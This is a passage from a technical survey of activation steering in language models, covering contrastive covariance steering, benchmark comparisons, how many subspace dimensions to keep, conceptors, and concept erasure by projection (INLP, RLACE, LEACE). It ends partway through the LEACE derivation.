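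One could also use differences in means and covariances together. Longstaff (1987), in *On Extensions to Fisher's Linear Discriminant Function*, combined Fisher's method, which compares means, with the Fukunaga-Koontz transform, which compares covariances.

The cancellation weakens as the number of classes C grows. If the other C − 1 classes all have the same average, the coefficient of δδᵀ becomes 1 − r/(C − 1)². For seven emotions it is 1 − r/36, so at r = 1 the displacement keeps 35/36 of its weight. This protects a concept that only shifts the average, but it equally protects any topic imbalance in the displacement. The filter removes topic only if the comparison classes vary enough along the topic direction, either within each class or between class averages.

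### A planted topic

Xenos and colleagues tested the filter on a nuisance they had introduced. They took ten AxBench concepts, grouped the instructions into five topics by their activations, and built two training sets of equal size. One set kept the natural mix of topics, and the other drew about 90% of its examples from a single topic.

On the skewed data, the unprojected displacement had a cosine of 0.849 with the planted topic direction, and its steering score fell by 46%, from 0.565 to 0.306. After projection, the cosine was 0.071 and the score fell by 12%, to 0.543. An oracle that used the topic labels to subtract the planted direction scored 0.583. The filter, which did not use those labels, closed about 86% of the gap between the unprojected vector and the oracle.

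This is good evidence that the mechanism works, although the test was probably favourable to it. The comparison classes presumably still covered several topics, so the contrast penalised the topic direction. Filtering would not remove a nuisance that varies mainly within the target class, such as the language axis in the earlier example, where the target texts were multilingual and the background was English.

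Real steering vectors also contain unrelated material. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) describes a mean-difference vector as covering a wide, entangled range of topics. Xenos and colleagues checked for this by applying the model's output layer to each direction and listing the highest-scoring words. For the concept of date-related programming in Qwen3-8B, the mean difference gave "negotiations", "conditions" and "interests", while contrastive covariance steering gave three fragments of date-handling code. This was one of two examples chosen as illustrations. In the other, for the concept of surprise, the mean difference did rank a relevant word, "wow", first.

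### Three models and four benchmarks

The main comparison used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The benchmarks were 50 AxBench concepts, the Big Five personality traits, seven emotions, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead models to repeat common falsehoods. A language model, Qwen2.5-32B, rated the outputs for the first three benchmarks.

The AxBench score runs from 0 to 2, as before. The personality and emotion scores run from 0 to 100 and give the strongest expression of the concept a method achieved while keeping both fluency and relevance above 85. The TruthfulQA score is the percentage of truthful answers multiplied by the percentage of informative ones, divided by 100. Two classifiers trained for the purpose judge truthfulness and informativeness.

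| Gemma-2-9B | TruthfulQA | AxBench | Big Five | Emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.5 | 0.17 | 60.7 | 23.2 |
| Prompting | 71.9 | 1.03 | 70.4 | 76.7 |
| Mean difference | 84.8 | 0.48 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
| PCA on the target class | 85.7 | 0.53 | 72.7 | 77.5 |
| Linear-AcT | 81.6 | 0.48 | 76.7 | 51.6 |
| Contrastive covariance steering, k = 32, r = 1 | 89.3 | 0.70 | 76.5 | 88.7 |
| Contrastive covariance steering, tuned | 92.2 | 0.84 | 82.4 | 89.4 |

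Linear-AcT rescales and shifts each coordinate of the activation at several layers. The other baselines were a representation-engineering direction, a spectral method that compares positive and negative examples, and a method that rotates activations. The tuned version of contrastive covariance steering beat all six baselines in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark. Its lead was clearest on AxBench, where it scored 0.28 to 0.32 higher than the best baseline and 0.36 to 0.47 higher than the mean difference.

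Prompting scored highest on AxBench in all three models, from 0.97 to 1.05. Contrastive covariance steering beat prompting on the other three benchmarks, but the prompt was only a short instruction to focus on the concept, and a better one might have closed some of the gaps. On TruthfulQA, Gemma did worse with that instruction than with no steering, so beating it there isn't very impressive. On Qwen3-8B, contrastive covariance steering beat prompting on personality by only 86.3 to 85.8.

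TruthfulQA has two classes, truthful and untruthful, so the displacement can cancel. The tuned value of r was 1 in five of six data splits, and at that value the displacement has no influence on the subspace. The method still did well, so the two classes evidently differed in how they varied, and the subspace retained a useful part of the displacement.

It isn't clear how much of this gain comes from greater truthfulness. When asked who collects baby teeth from under pillows, the unsteered Qwen3-8B replied that it had no comment, which counts as truthful but uninformative. The steered model replied that some people believe fairies do, but this is a myth. A direction that only makes the model answer more often could raise the score considerably.

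### What the centring and the filter contribute

On AxBench, Xenos and colleagues applied the filter to the ordinary mean difference, which uses negatives without any particular concept, and to the displacement from the grand mean. The filter raised the score of the mean difference by 0.28 to 0.36 and that of the displacement by 0.17 to 0.19. Subtracting the displacement's gain from the full method's lead over the mean difference suggests that centring on the grand mean, without the filter, added between 0.17 and 0.30. The choice of negatives therefore mattered about as much as the filter.

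One possible reason is that AxBench's positive and negative examples have different authors. Positive examples of other concepts share an author with the target concept's positives, so using them as the reference should cancel this difference. If this is the reason, centring might help less on datasets whose positive and negative examples share an author.

The method doesn't need many comparison concepts. In a test with 20 target concepts, Xenos and colleagues started with only the concept-free negatives and added up to 50 other concepts, drawn at random from a pool of 470, repeating each draw five times. The first five to ten concepts brought most of the improvement. The average score was 0.811 with ten, peaked at 0.814 with 20 and was lower with 50, perhaps because a larger set is more likely to include concepts related to the target. The starting point is also the two-class case, so some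 of the early improvement may come from the displacement no longer cancelling.

*Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) instead feeds the model only the question, estimates the directions specific to each question, and projects them out of a vector meant to change how the model reasons. The paper calls this a heuristic, because the unwanted part of the vector may not lie exactly in the subspace those directions span.

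Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They amplified the features that best separated positive from negative examples and then computed the mean difference. On Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the success rate by 2 to 16 percentage points on six concepts, but each concept had 50 test prompts, so a 2-point gain is a difference of one prompt.

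Filtering can also remove the part of a vector that produces the steering effect. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) took steering vectors averaged over answers and removed the leading principal component of the differences between positive and negative examples, which consistently weakened steering.

### Long conversations and human raters

Steering tends to deteriorate over a long conversation because the model's input includes its own earlier steered text. Xenos and colleagues tested each method on Qwen3-8B in 30 conversations of 20 turns, covering five AxBench concepts. They counted the replies that a language model rated at least 1 out of 2 for both the concept and fluency, and averaged the counts over the first three turns and over the last three.

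| Replies on-concept and fluent | First three turns | Last three turns |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive covariance steering | 93% | 80% |
| System prompt | 91% | 71% |
| Linear-AcT | 52% | 37% |
| Mean difference | 36% | 10% |
| PCA | 9% | 4% |

The two leading methods declined for different reasons. With the system prompt, every reply stayed fluent, but the share that expressed the concept fell from 91% to 71%. With contrastive covariance steering, nearly every reply still expressed the concept, but the share of fluent replies fell from 98% to 83%. Steering with the mean difference failed mostly because the model got stuck repeating itself. Nobody scored whether the later replies answered the user, so a fluent reply about the concept counted as a success even if it ignored the question.

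Twenty-three people also rated 296 single responses on ten concepts, without knowing which method produced each one. They ranked the five methods they saw in the same order as the language model did. Contrastive covariance steering averaged 1.01 on the AxBench scale, and second-place Linear-AcT averaged at most 0.66. Contrastive covariance steering won 58 to 67% of the direct comparisons, depending on the other method.

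The human study supports the ranking better than it supports individual scores. Most responses had only one rater, and when several people rated the same response, they agreed on the concept rating only 55% of the time. The correlation between people's ratings and the language model's was 0.55 for the concept but 0.19 for fluency, partly because people gave 77% of the responses full marks. The concepts excluded code, mathematics and punctuation, and the five methods did not include prompting.

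### How much depends on tuning

Xenos and colleagues chose k and r separately for each concept, using three-fold cross-validation on the evaluation prompts. They then picked the strength with the highest score for every method, without cross-validation, but the mean difference had no other settings to tune. AxBench has only ten prompts per concept, so some of the lead with tuned k and r is probably luck.

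The chosen weights look erratic, ranging from 0 to 300 on AxBench. For a concept about specific names, tuning gave r = 10 on Llama, 0 on Qwen and 300 on Gemma. In 17 of the 150 combinations of AxBench concept and model, r was at least 100, which strongly favours directions along which the other classes hardly vary.

At the other extreme, r = 0 means no contrast, so the comparison classes contribute only the grand mean. Tuning chose r = 0 for 8 of the 150 AxBench combinations, 5 of the 21 emotion combinations and 2 of the 15 personality combinations. All five emotion cases were for negative emotions (contempt twice, and anger, fear and sadness once each). Negative emotions might share a component that the contrast would wrongly remove, but five of the seven emotions are negative, so the pattern could easily be chance.

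Tuning accounts for only part of the method's lead. With k = 32 and r = 1 for every concept, the method beat all the other activation methods in 10 of the 12 comparisons, and both exceptions were on personality. Tuning added 0.14 to 0.19 on AxBench, about half the tuned method's lead over the best baseline.

The lead of contrastive covariance steering shrinks as the quality requirement gets stricter. Averaged over the three models, it raised the AxBench score by 404% over no steering, compared with 198% for Linear-AcT and 193% for PCA. When Xenos and colleagues required fluency and relevance of at least 1.5 out of 2, the gains were 184%, 138% and 119% respectively, on the 32 concepts for which every method could meet the requirement. At 1.6, only 11 concepts remained, and the gains were 91% for contrastive covariance steering and 87% for PCA. On personality, Linear-AcT overtook contrastive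 covariance steering when the threshold rose from 85 to 90, but its average excluded one trait for which it had no acceptable setting on Gemma.

### PCA and the mean difference retested

In these AxBench results, PCA beat the mean difference, which gained only 143% over no steering. The original AxBench study found the opposite, and so did an independent retest in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built SteerEval, a benchmark of 72 concepts from personality, sentiment and language style, for that paper. They wrote positive and negative answers that differed as little as possible and chose the steering strength on separate validation data. The table shows their average scores over all nine groups of concepts, on a 0–4 scale that combines concept, relevance and fluency.

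| Method in SteerEval | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| PCA | 1.11 | 1.04 | 1.11 |
| Mean difference | 1.98 | 1.84 | 1.89 |
| RePS, a trained vector | 2.56 | 2.18 | 2.22 |
| Prompting, no examples | 3.10 | 2.90 | 2.90 |

The results probably disagree partly because "PCA" refers to different procedures. Xenos and colleagues tuned the number of components for each concept, whereas AxBench always used only the first. Closely matched answers also make the mean difference work better.

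The mean difference worked much better for broad targets than for specific ones. For broad aims such as expressing autonomy, it scored about 3.0 on Gemma, level with prompting. When the target was a particular word or phrase, such as "self-authored", it scored below 0.1, compared with 3.1 for prompting. Xu and colleagues warn that a language model assigned these scores and may misjudge such fine-grained targets.

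*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 methods for side effects on two Gemma-2 models. On the smaller model, the mean difference raised the concept rating by 0.31 out of 2 but lowered relevance by 0.27 and fluency by 0.26. Prompting raised the concept rating by 0.96 and lowered relevance by 0.11, with almost no effect on fluency. PCA improved the overall score by less than 0.1, too little to be included in this comparison. With prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish, the mean difference expressed the concept just as strongly but lowered relevance by 0.61 and fluency by 0.58.

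Yang and colleagues then combined eleven measures of side effects, including effects on general knowledge, mathematics and social bias. No activation method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without causing worse side effects. This was true even of A-PSR, a trained method from *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) that beats prompting on AxBench's score.

Neither benchmark included contrastive covariance steering. Xenos and colleagues did not compare it with trained vectors such as RePS or A-PSR, or measure its effects on knowledge and mathematics.

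## How many dimensions to keep

Contrastive PCA ranks directions but does not determine how many of them belong to the concept, so the researcher has to choose k, the number of directions in the subspace. If k is too small, the projection discards part of the concept, and if it is too large, the projection keeps shared structure and noise.

### Too few dimensions, or too many

If k is too small, projection can merge distinct concepts. For example, the seven days of the week can be represented as equally spaced points on a circle. Projecting them onto the line through Monday and the circle's center gives Tuesday the same position as Sunday, Wednesday the same as Saturday, and Thursday the same as Friday. Keeping a second dimension separates each pair.

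The toy model shows the opposite problem. At a contrast weight of 1, the eigenvalues are 3 for the concept and 0 for both topic and noise. The first component is the concept, but any direction in the plane of topic and noise is an equally valid second component. If the software returns the noise axis, the projector for k = 2 still turns the mean difference (3, 2, 0) into (0, 2, 0). If it returns the topic axis, the projector leaves the mean difference unchanged. A direction halfway between the two gives (1.5, 2, 1.5), whose cosine with the concept axis is 0.69.

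In real data, sampling error breaks the tie. With 1,000 examples in each set, the topic entry has a standard error of 0.57 and the noise entry about 0.0006. Topic therefore comes second whenever its error is positive, which is about half the time. Keeping two dimensions here is thus about equally likely to give a clean filter or no filter.

The number of examples also limits k. Since n centred activations span at most n − 1 dimensions, PCA on pooled data with k = n − 1 fully preserves the training activations and their mean difference, which is a linear combination of them. Contrastive PCA with n target examples has at most n − 1 positive eigenvalues, however large the background set is. Any further component has at least as much weighted background variance as target variance, so there is little reason to keep it.

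### How much a random subspace keeps

Even a random subspace usually keeps part of a vector, so a researcher needs to know how much to expect by chance. If P projects onto a k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space, the projection of a unit vector v has squared length vᵀPv. The average of P over all orientations of the subspace is a multiple of the identity matrix, because no direction is special. The trace of P is always k, so this average is (k/d)I, and the expected share of squared length is k/d. For 32 dimensions out of 4,096, this is 0.8%, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points. The corresponding share of unsquared length is about 9%, so it matters which of the two a paper reports.

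Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, made this comparison for language. They gave models the same mathematics problems in eleven languages, subtracted each problem's average activation across the languages, and ran PCA on what was left, after scaling each remainder to length one. They then measured how much of the squared difference between two translations of a new problem fell inside the subspace. These are the results for one layer of Qwen2.5-7B:

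| Dimensions kept | Language subspace | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 47.9% | 0.28% |
| 20 | 56.5% | 0.56% |
| 100 | 74.0% | 2.76% |

The random column closely matches k/d. The language column has no obvious stopping point. The first ten dimensions capture an average of 4.8 percentage points each. The last eighty capture only 0.2 each, but 0.2 is still about eight times what a random dimension would add.

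Ordinary PCA with the same k is a better baseline for a concept subspace than a random subspace, which, like a random steering vector, is easy to beat. Punglia and colleagues also ran ordinary PCA on activations from the first set of problems, without using language labels, and then measured how much each subspace captured on a second set. They also built a subspace from the average activation of each language. At the layer of GLM-Z1-9B where that subspace captured least, it captured 32.8% with ten dimensions, compared with 34.6% for ordinary PCA and 39.5% for PCA within problems. Much of the advantage over a random subspace evidently comes from choosing directions in which activations vary a lot for any reason.

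### Eigenvalue gaps and principal angles

A subspace is of little use if a new sample of the same data would produce a different one. The gap between eigenvalue k and eigenvalue k + 1 gives a warning. Suppose a 2 × 2 covariance matrix should be diagonal, with entries λ₁ and λ₂, but sampling error adds an entry e off the diagonal. The first eigenvector then rotates by an angle φ, where

tan 2φ = 2e / (λ₁ − λ₂)

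In the toy model with 1,000 examples per set, the typical error e between topic and concept is about 0.2. At a contrast weight of 1, the gap is 3 and the first component rotates by about 4 degrees. At a weight of 0.7, just above the point where the concept overtakes topic, the gap is 0.6 and the rotation is about 17 degrees. Errors in the variances could also reverse the order. Small gaps among the first k eigenvalues don't harm the projector, because it depends only on the span of the first k eigenvectors.

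Two subspaces can be compared directly by their principal angles. If the columns of U and V are orthonormal bases for the two subspaces, the singular values of UᵀV are the cosines of these angles. The smallest angle is between the closest pair of unit vectors, one from each subspace. Each later angle is between the closest pair perpendicular to the earlier ones. The average squared cosine is the overlap, which is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. *Keep It CALM* (2026), a study of unsafe content in image generation, notes that independent random subspaces have an expected overlap of k/d.

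A researcher can split the data in half, compute the subspace from each half and measure the overlap. In the toy model at a weight of 1, the overlap for k = 1 is close to 1. For k = 2, one half may give the concept and topic directions, while the other gives the concept direction and a noise direction. The cosines are then 1 and 0, so the overlap falls to 0.5.

The smallest angle alone can be misleading, because large subspaces come fairly close to each other by chance. The smallest angle between two random 32-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space is typically about 80 degrees. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), which studies how models represent arithmetic, therefore draws 1,000 random pairs of subspaces with the same numbers of dimensions as the pair being compared, and uses the fifth percentile of their smallest angles as the reference.

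A subspace can be stable across samples without representing the concept. In the toy target data, ordinary PCA finds the topic direction first, and the gap to the next eigenvalue is 5, so PCA would return the same wrong direction for every sample.

### Rules for choosing k

The most common rule keeps enough components to explain a fixed share of the variance. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) uses 90%, then repeats the analysis with k = 1, k = 3 and other thresholds to see whether the conclusions change. On the toy target data, where topic alone explains 69% of the variance, the 90% rule keeps both topic and the concept.

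The same variance threshold can also give very different values of k. In tests of six language models, *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) found that 30 components explained from 40% to 90% of the variance, so a 90% threshold would keep about 30 components in the best case and many more in the worst. Strict thresholds also tend to keep noise when data are scarce, as *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) found with a 98% threshold.

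A scree plot shows the eigenvalues from largest to smallest, and the researcher cuts where the curve levels off. Choosing that point can take judgement even in three dimensions. In the toy example, the target eigenvalues are 9, 4 and 0.01. The largest drop comes after the first and the largest ratio after the second, but neither cut isolates the concept. The contrastive eigenvalues, 3, 0 and 0, have an obvious break in the right place, so the plot is more useful after accounting for the background.

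*Neural FOXP2* (2026) looks for directions that control a model's language. To choose the number of dimensions, k, it requires a large enough ratio between successive singular values and sets an upper limit on k. It also checks that the subspace is stable by resampling the data and measuring the median overlap between the resulting subspaces.

Sometimes the right number of dimensions to keep is zero. Hawke and colleagues describe a method that first tests whether the target has any structure that the background lacks, and estimates the number of dimensions only if it does. The permutation test in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* kept no directions in 20 of 1,465 combinations of model, task, layer and concept. For contrastive PCA, one could centre both sets, shuffle the examples between target and background many times, and keep only the directions whose eigenvalues exceed those from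 the shuffled data. In the toy model with 1,000 examples per set, shuffling would usually give a top eigenvalue of around 0.5, well below the concept's eigenvalue of 3.

For steering, it seems more natural to try several values of k and keep the one that works best, but the best k then depends on how one defines success. Punglia and colleagues weakened the language component of Qwen2.5-7B's activations in the middle layers and strengthened it in the upper ones. The most accurate version used ten dimensions and raised the share of correct answers from 62.8% to 65.8%. It also made the model switch out of the question's language more often, so the share of answers that were both correct and in the right language fell from 62.6% to 53.8%. A one-dimensional version instead raised that share to 64.2%.

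The 1.6-point gain is not yet strong evidence for k = 1. Punglia and colleagues chose the k = 1 version from 37 configurations using the same problems they used to report its score, and they say the result needs confirmation on new problems. The two versions also differed in edit strength.

### The values that tuning selected

Contrastive covariance steering provides a larger set of tuned values. Xenos and colleagues chose k from 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 for each of 50 AxBench concepts on three models. Their tables give the following totals:

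| k selected | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations of concept and model | 36 | 32 | 26 | 19 | 22 | 15 |

The tuned number of dimensions, k, was four or fewer in 94 of the 150 cases. The values vary too much between models to be read as the size of each concept. For medical and scientific terms, k was 32 on Llama, 2 on Qwen and 1 on Gemma. Only two of the 50 concepts received the same k on all three models, and about one would do so by chance if each model's values were drawn independently from its own distribution. The models might represent the same concept in different numbers of dimensions, but with ten prompts per concept, chance is a simpler explanation. On TruthfulQA, the tuned k for Qwen was 8 on one split of the data and 32 on the other.

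With k fixed at 32 and the contrast weight r still tuned, the method beat all the other activation methods in 11 of 12 comparisons. The exception was personality on Llama, where Linear-AcT scored 82.9 and the fixed-k version 81.2. On AxBench, fixing k lowered the score by only 0.03 on Llama and 0.02 on Gemma. Fixing r at 1 as well lowered it by a further 0.14 and 0.12. Tuning the contrast weight evidently mattered more than tuning the number of dimensions, probably because the displacement has only a small component along most of the extra directions.

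### Conceptors as a soft cutoff

Suppose a researcher has 275 vectors, each the average activation of a model playing one role, such as a pirate or an accountant. After centring, they span up to 274 dimensions. Many of these probably capture little except the topics the characters discussed, so keeping all 274 would be a mistake. Keeping ten is better, but it treats the tenth direction as fully part of the role and the eleventh as irrelevant, even if their eigenvalues are 1.02 and 0.98.

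A conceptor replaces this hard cutoff with a gradual one. Herbert Jaeger introduced conceptors to control recurrent neural networks, and Postmus and Abreu later used them to steer language models in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors* (2024). A conceptor is the matrix C that minimises

average of ‖x − Cx‖² + a⁻²‖C‖²

where ‖C‖² is the sum of the squared entries of C, and the number a is the aperture, which many papers write as α. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, scaling by a factor c costs (1 − c)²λ in lost signal and a⁻²c² in penalty. Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives

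c = λ / (λ + a⁻²)

At an aperture of 1, the tenth and eleventh role directions get factors of 0.505 and 0.495, so it hardly matters which of these nearly tied directions ranks higher. One could transplant a role from a donor activation g into an activation h by computing h + C(g − h), which replaces the strongly role-related parts of h and leaves the rest mostly unchanged.

For the toy target covariance, an aperture of 1 gives factors of 0.90 for topic, 0.80 for the concept and 0.01 for noise. Their average, 0.57, is the quota. Multiplying the quota by d gives 1.71, a kind of effective number of dimensions. At an aperture of 10, the noise factor rises to 0.5 and the effective number to 2.5. The researcher still has to choose the aperture, a, in place of k.

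Nor does a soft cutoff separate the concept from topic. This conceptor turns the mean difference (3, 2, 0) into (2.7, 1.6, 0), in which topic is slightly more dominant than before. It needs a background, and conceptors can include one through operations modelled on logic:

NOT C = I − C

A AND B = (A⁻¹ + B⁻¹ − I)⁻¹

Combining the target conceptor with the negation of the background conceptor, both at an aperture of 1, scales topic by 0.10, the concept by 0.44 and noise by 0.01. The mean difference becomes about (0.30, 0.89, 0), and its cosine with the concept axis is 0.95. This works as a soft version of contrastive PCA.

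### Conceptors in language models

In *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) built conceptors for sentiment, political leaning and depression in two Gemma-2 models and Qwen-2.5-3B. They built each one from 100 pairs of sentences, pooling both ends of the concept.

On the Gemma models, the top ten directions of the pooled sentiment activations contained at least 95% of the squared length of the difference between the positive and negative averages. The top ten directions from one group alone contained about 10%. Pooling should have this effect because it adds the difference between the groups to the variance. It also brings in any differences between the groups that are unrelated to sentiment.

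Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues propose using the quota to choose a layer. They compared it, layer by layer, with how well a classifier separated the concept on public datasets. On Qwen, the quota correlated with this separation at between 0.84 and 0.96 for five of six datasets, whereas the share of variance in the top ten components correlated at 0.30 at most. On the smaller Gemma model, the two measures did about equally well.

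These correlations are high, but the quota doesn't use the labels. Shuffling which sentences count as positive would leave it unchanged, so it must follow something else that changes along with separability from layer to layer. This may be the size of the activations, because larger activations raise every eigenvalue and therefore the quota. Computing the quota on unrelated sentences would be a useful check.

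At the aperture of 10 used for this comparison, the cutoff was hardly soft. For sentiment on the smaller Gemma model, the factors for 200 sentences added up to 196.4 on average, out of a possible 200, so the conceptor was close to an ordinary projector onto the span of the training sentences. For steering, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues also tried much smaller apertures.

Steering counted as a success when it raised a classifier's score for the target, which would happen about half the time if steering had no effect. On 500 new prompts, the conceptor succeeded for sentiment in 68% of cases on the smaller Gemma model and 72% on the larger one, compared with 56% and 61% for the best additive method. For politics and depression, the conceptor succeeded in 53 to 60% of cases and the best additive method in 50 to 55%.

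The additive methods were at a disadvantage. The one labelled as a mean difference subtracted the average of random sentences from the average of positive and negative text combined, so it pointed towards neither. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues chose this deliberately, to steer towards the concept as a whole, but their comparison doesn't show how conceptors would perform against the ordinary mean difference.

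Blending a conceptor's output with the original activation also produced fewer runaway outputs, which the study defines as an average length more than twice that of unsteered outputs. They occurred in 13% of configurations, compared with 38% when the conceptor's output replaced the activation completely, 30% for the mean difference, and 58% for adding an average activation.

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tested the logical operations on two related concepts, abortion and LGBTQ rights, whose subspaces had an overlap of about 0.50. They combined the abortion conceptor with the negation of the LGBTQ rights conceptor and gave the smaller Gemma model 300 multiple-choice questions. The average probability of the option about abortion alone rose from 0.20 to 0.27, and that of the option about LGBTQ rights alone fell from 0.31 to 0.22.

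The paper describes sentiment and politics as nearly perpendicular, with an overlap of 0.19, but two random ten-dimensional subspaces of this model would overlap by only about 0.004. Because the method doesn't centre the activations, the leading direction for every concept is probably close to the average activation of any text, and sharing one direction out of ten is enough to give an overlap of 0.10.

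### A large subspace and a one-dimensional edit

The number of dimensions in a subspace can differ from the number of directions in which an edit moves activations. Contrastive covariance steering, for example, filters a vector through a 32-dimensional subspace (k = 32), but adding the filtered vector moves activations along only one direction, as Huang notes.

*Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (Zhou, McCoy and Frank, 2026) studies verb bias, which is how strongly a verb is biased toward one of two structures, "gave her a book" or "gave a book to her". A model that has just read one of these structures becomes more likely to use it again. Zhou and colleagues extracted 2,200 steering vectors from such contexts in Llama-2-13B, covering 22 verbs, and reduced the vectors to 50 principal components. They then scaled each component to unit variance and fitted a regression to predict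 verb bias from the 50 coordinates.

To give a vector a new bias, they changed only the five coordinates with the largest regression coefficients. If β_S contains those coefficients and the prediction has to change by t, the smallest change that achieves this is

Δz = t β_S / ‖β_S‖²

With two coefficients, 3 and 4, and t = 5, the change is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. Editing only the coordinate with coefficient 4 would require a change of 1.25. Selecting more coordinates therefore gives a different direction and a shorter step. For any one selection, though, every edit is a multiple of the same vector β_S, so different verbs move by different amounts along the same line.

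The edits worked as intended. Before editing, verbs that preferred "gave a book to her" pushed the model further towards that structure, and reversing their biases reversed the pattern. Giving every verb the same bias almost removed the differences between them. Editing one component, five or all 50 produced results that did not differ significantly. This suggests that one component was enough, but it cannot show whether verb bias occupies several dimensions, because each edit moved vectors in only one direction.

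The 22 verbs also have only 22 distinct bias values, so a regression on 50 coordinates could fit them almost perfectly by identifying each verb. Zhou and colleagues therefore left out one verb at a time and predicted its bias from the others. The rank correlation between predicted and true bias reached about 0.8 by layer 10, so the regression generalised to verbs it had not been fitted on.

The table compares the main kinds of edit by the change they make to a vector h:

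| Edit | Change to h | Directions of movement |
|---|---|---|
| Add a filtered mean difference | βPm | 1 |
| Set verb bias to a chosen value | A multiple of one fixed vector, depending on h | 1 |
| Remove a subspace | −Ph | Up to k |
| Replace h with Ch | −(I − C)h | Up to d |

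## Removing a concept by projection

The projector that isolates a concept can also remove it. A researcher might remove a concept to make a classifier ignore gender, or to test whether a model depends on it. The basic edit often leaves enough information for a new classifier to recover the concept.

### What the edit guarantees

With P = WWᵀ as before, the edit is

h′ = h − Ph = (I − P)h

Since Wᵀ(I − P) = Wᵀ − Wᵀ = 0, the edited activation has no component in the subspace. The part of h perpendicular to the subspace stays the same. This is also the smallest change that works. If g is any other vector with no component in the subspace, then h − g splits into two perpendicular parts, Ph and (I − P)h − g, so

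‖h − g‖² = ‖Ph‖² + ‖(I − P)h − g‖² ≥ ‖Ph‖²

The edit shortens h unless Ph is already zero, and zero is not always a neutral value. If polite texts have a concept coordinate of 10 and rude texts 8, setting it to 0 moves every activation far outside the normal range. Subtracting P(h − μ), where μ is the mean activation, sets the coordinate to its average, which is 9 if the two groups are the same size. Both versions remove the same information, because their results differ only by a constant.

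### Correlated features still reveal the concept

Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, give an example with two-dimensional activations. One axis represents whether a verb is singular or plural, and the other represents which verb it is. In their imaginary text, 70% of the verbs are "goes" and 30% are "walk", so "go" is always singular and "walk" always plural. Projecting out the number axis leaves the verb axis, which still contains all 0.88 bits of information about number in the 70/30 split. Hiding the number completely would require removing both axes.

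The toy model has a milder version of this problem. Projecting out the true concept axis changes the mean difference from (3, 2, 0) to (3, 0, 0). The topic axis has a standard deviation of 3, so the two sets are still one standard deviation apart along it, and a classifier that uses only topic would have an AUROC of about 0.76 if the data are normally distributed. Blocking that classifier requires removing the direction of (3, 2, 0), which takes out more topic than politeness.

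The researcher must therefore choose between removing the concept's own direction and removing everything a linear model could use to predict the concept. Most erasure methods do the latter.

### Removing one classifier after another

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and co-workers introduced in 2020, works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier, with weights w, to predict the concept.
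2. Replace every activation h with h − w(wᵀh)/‖w‖².
3. Repeat until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common class.

INLP can take many rounds. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) used it to remove 18 part-of-speech categories from BERT's 768-dimensional activations. After 20 rounds, INLP had removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier still did better than guessing the most common category. Their own method removed 17 dimensions.

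INLP is inefficient because the direction that best predicts a concept is not always the one whose removal best hides it. If w has length one, removing it changes the difference between the class means from m to m − w(wᵀm), which is zero only if w is parallel to m. In the earlier classifier example, the concept adds (1, 0), but correlated noise makes the best weights proportional to (5.5, −4.5). Removing that direction leaves a mean difference of (0.40, 0.49), which is 63% as long as the original. INLP would need a second round, which would remove the only remaining dimension. Removing only the first coordinate would have made the class means equal.

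RLACE, a later method, trains a projection against a classifier that tries to recover the concept. It began as an attempt by INLP's first author to prove that INLP was optimal, which turned out to be false for classification. For PCA the corresponding claim is true, because the variance inside a subspace and the variance outside it always add up to the same total:

tr(PC) + tr((I − P)C) = tr(C)

Orthogonal projection splits the total variance into the part a subspace captures and the part left after removing it, so the subspace that captures the most variance leaves the least. A classifier's loss does not split this way, since two different subspaces can each be enough to predict the label.

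Fabien, a researcher at SaferAI, used swapping tests and found a similar difference in GPT-J. A classifier's gender direction captured little of what makes the model predict "she" or "he". The RLACE direction worked on harder sentences, and to some extent on French ones, although it was trained only on simple English sentences.

### LEACE: erasing with the least change

Belrose and colleagues start by working out exactly what a linear predictor needs. Let z be 1 for examples with the concept and 0 for the others. They prove that the following statements are equivalent:

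- No linear predictor of z does better than the best constant, for any convex loss.
- Both classes have the same average activation.
- Every coordinate of h has zero covariance with z.

This condition is called linear guardedness. If the class averages are equal, a linear predictor can't do better than a constant. By Jensen's inequality, its average convex loss over each class is at least its loss at the class average. Both classes have the same average, so always predicting its output at that point does at least as well. If the averages differ, adding a small multiple of mᵀh to the best constant predictor lowers the cross-entropy loss.

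The next step is to find the smallest edit that makes the covariance zero. Write G = Cov(h, z), which is a multiple of m, and let ẑ = GᵀC⁻¹(h − μ) be the best linear prediction of z, up to a constant. If the edit subtracts Δ, a linear function of h plus a constant, then Δ must satisfy Cov(Δ, z) = G. The error z − ẑ is uncorrelated with every linear function of h, so Cov(Δ, ẑ) = G as well. For any direction u, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

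E[(uᵀΔ)²] ≥ (uᵀG)² / Var(ẑ)

Setting Δ = Gẑ/Var(ẑ) reaches this lower bound in every direction at once. It therefore minimises the expected squared change not only in ordinary length but also in any norm that comes from an inner product. Written out, the LEACE edit for a concept with two values is

r(h) = h − m · mᵀC⁻¹(h − μ) / (mᵀC⁻¹m)

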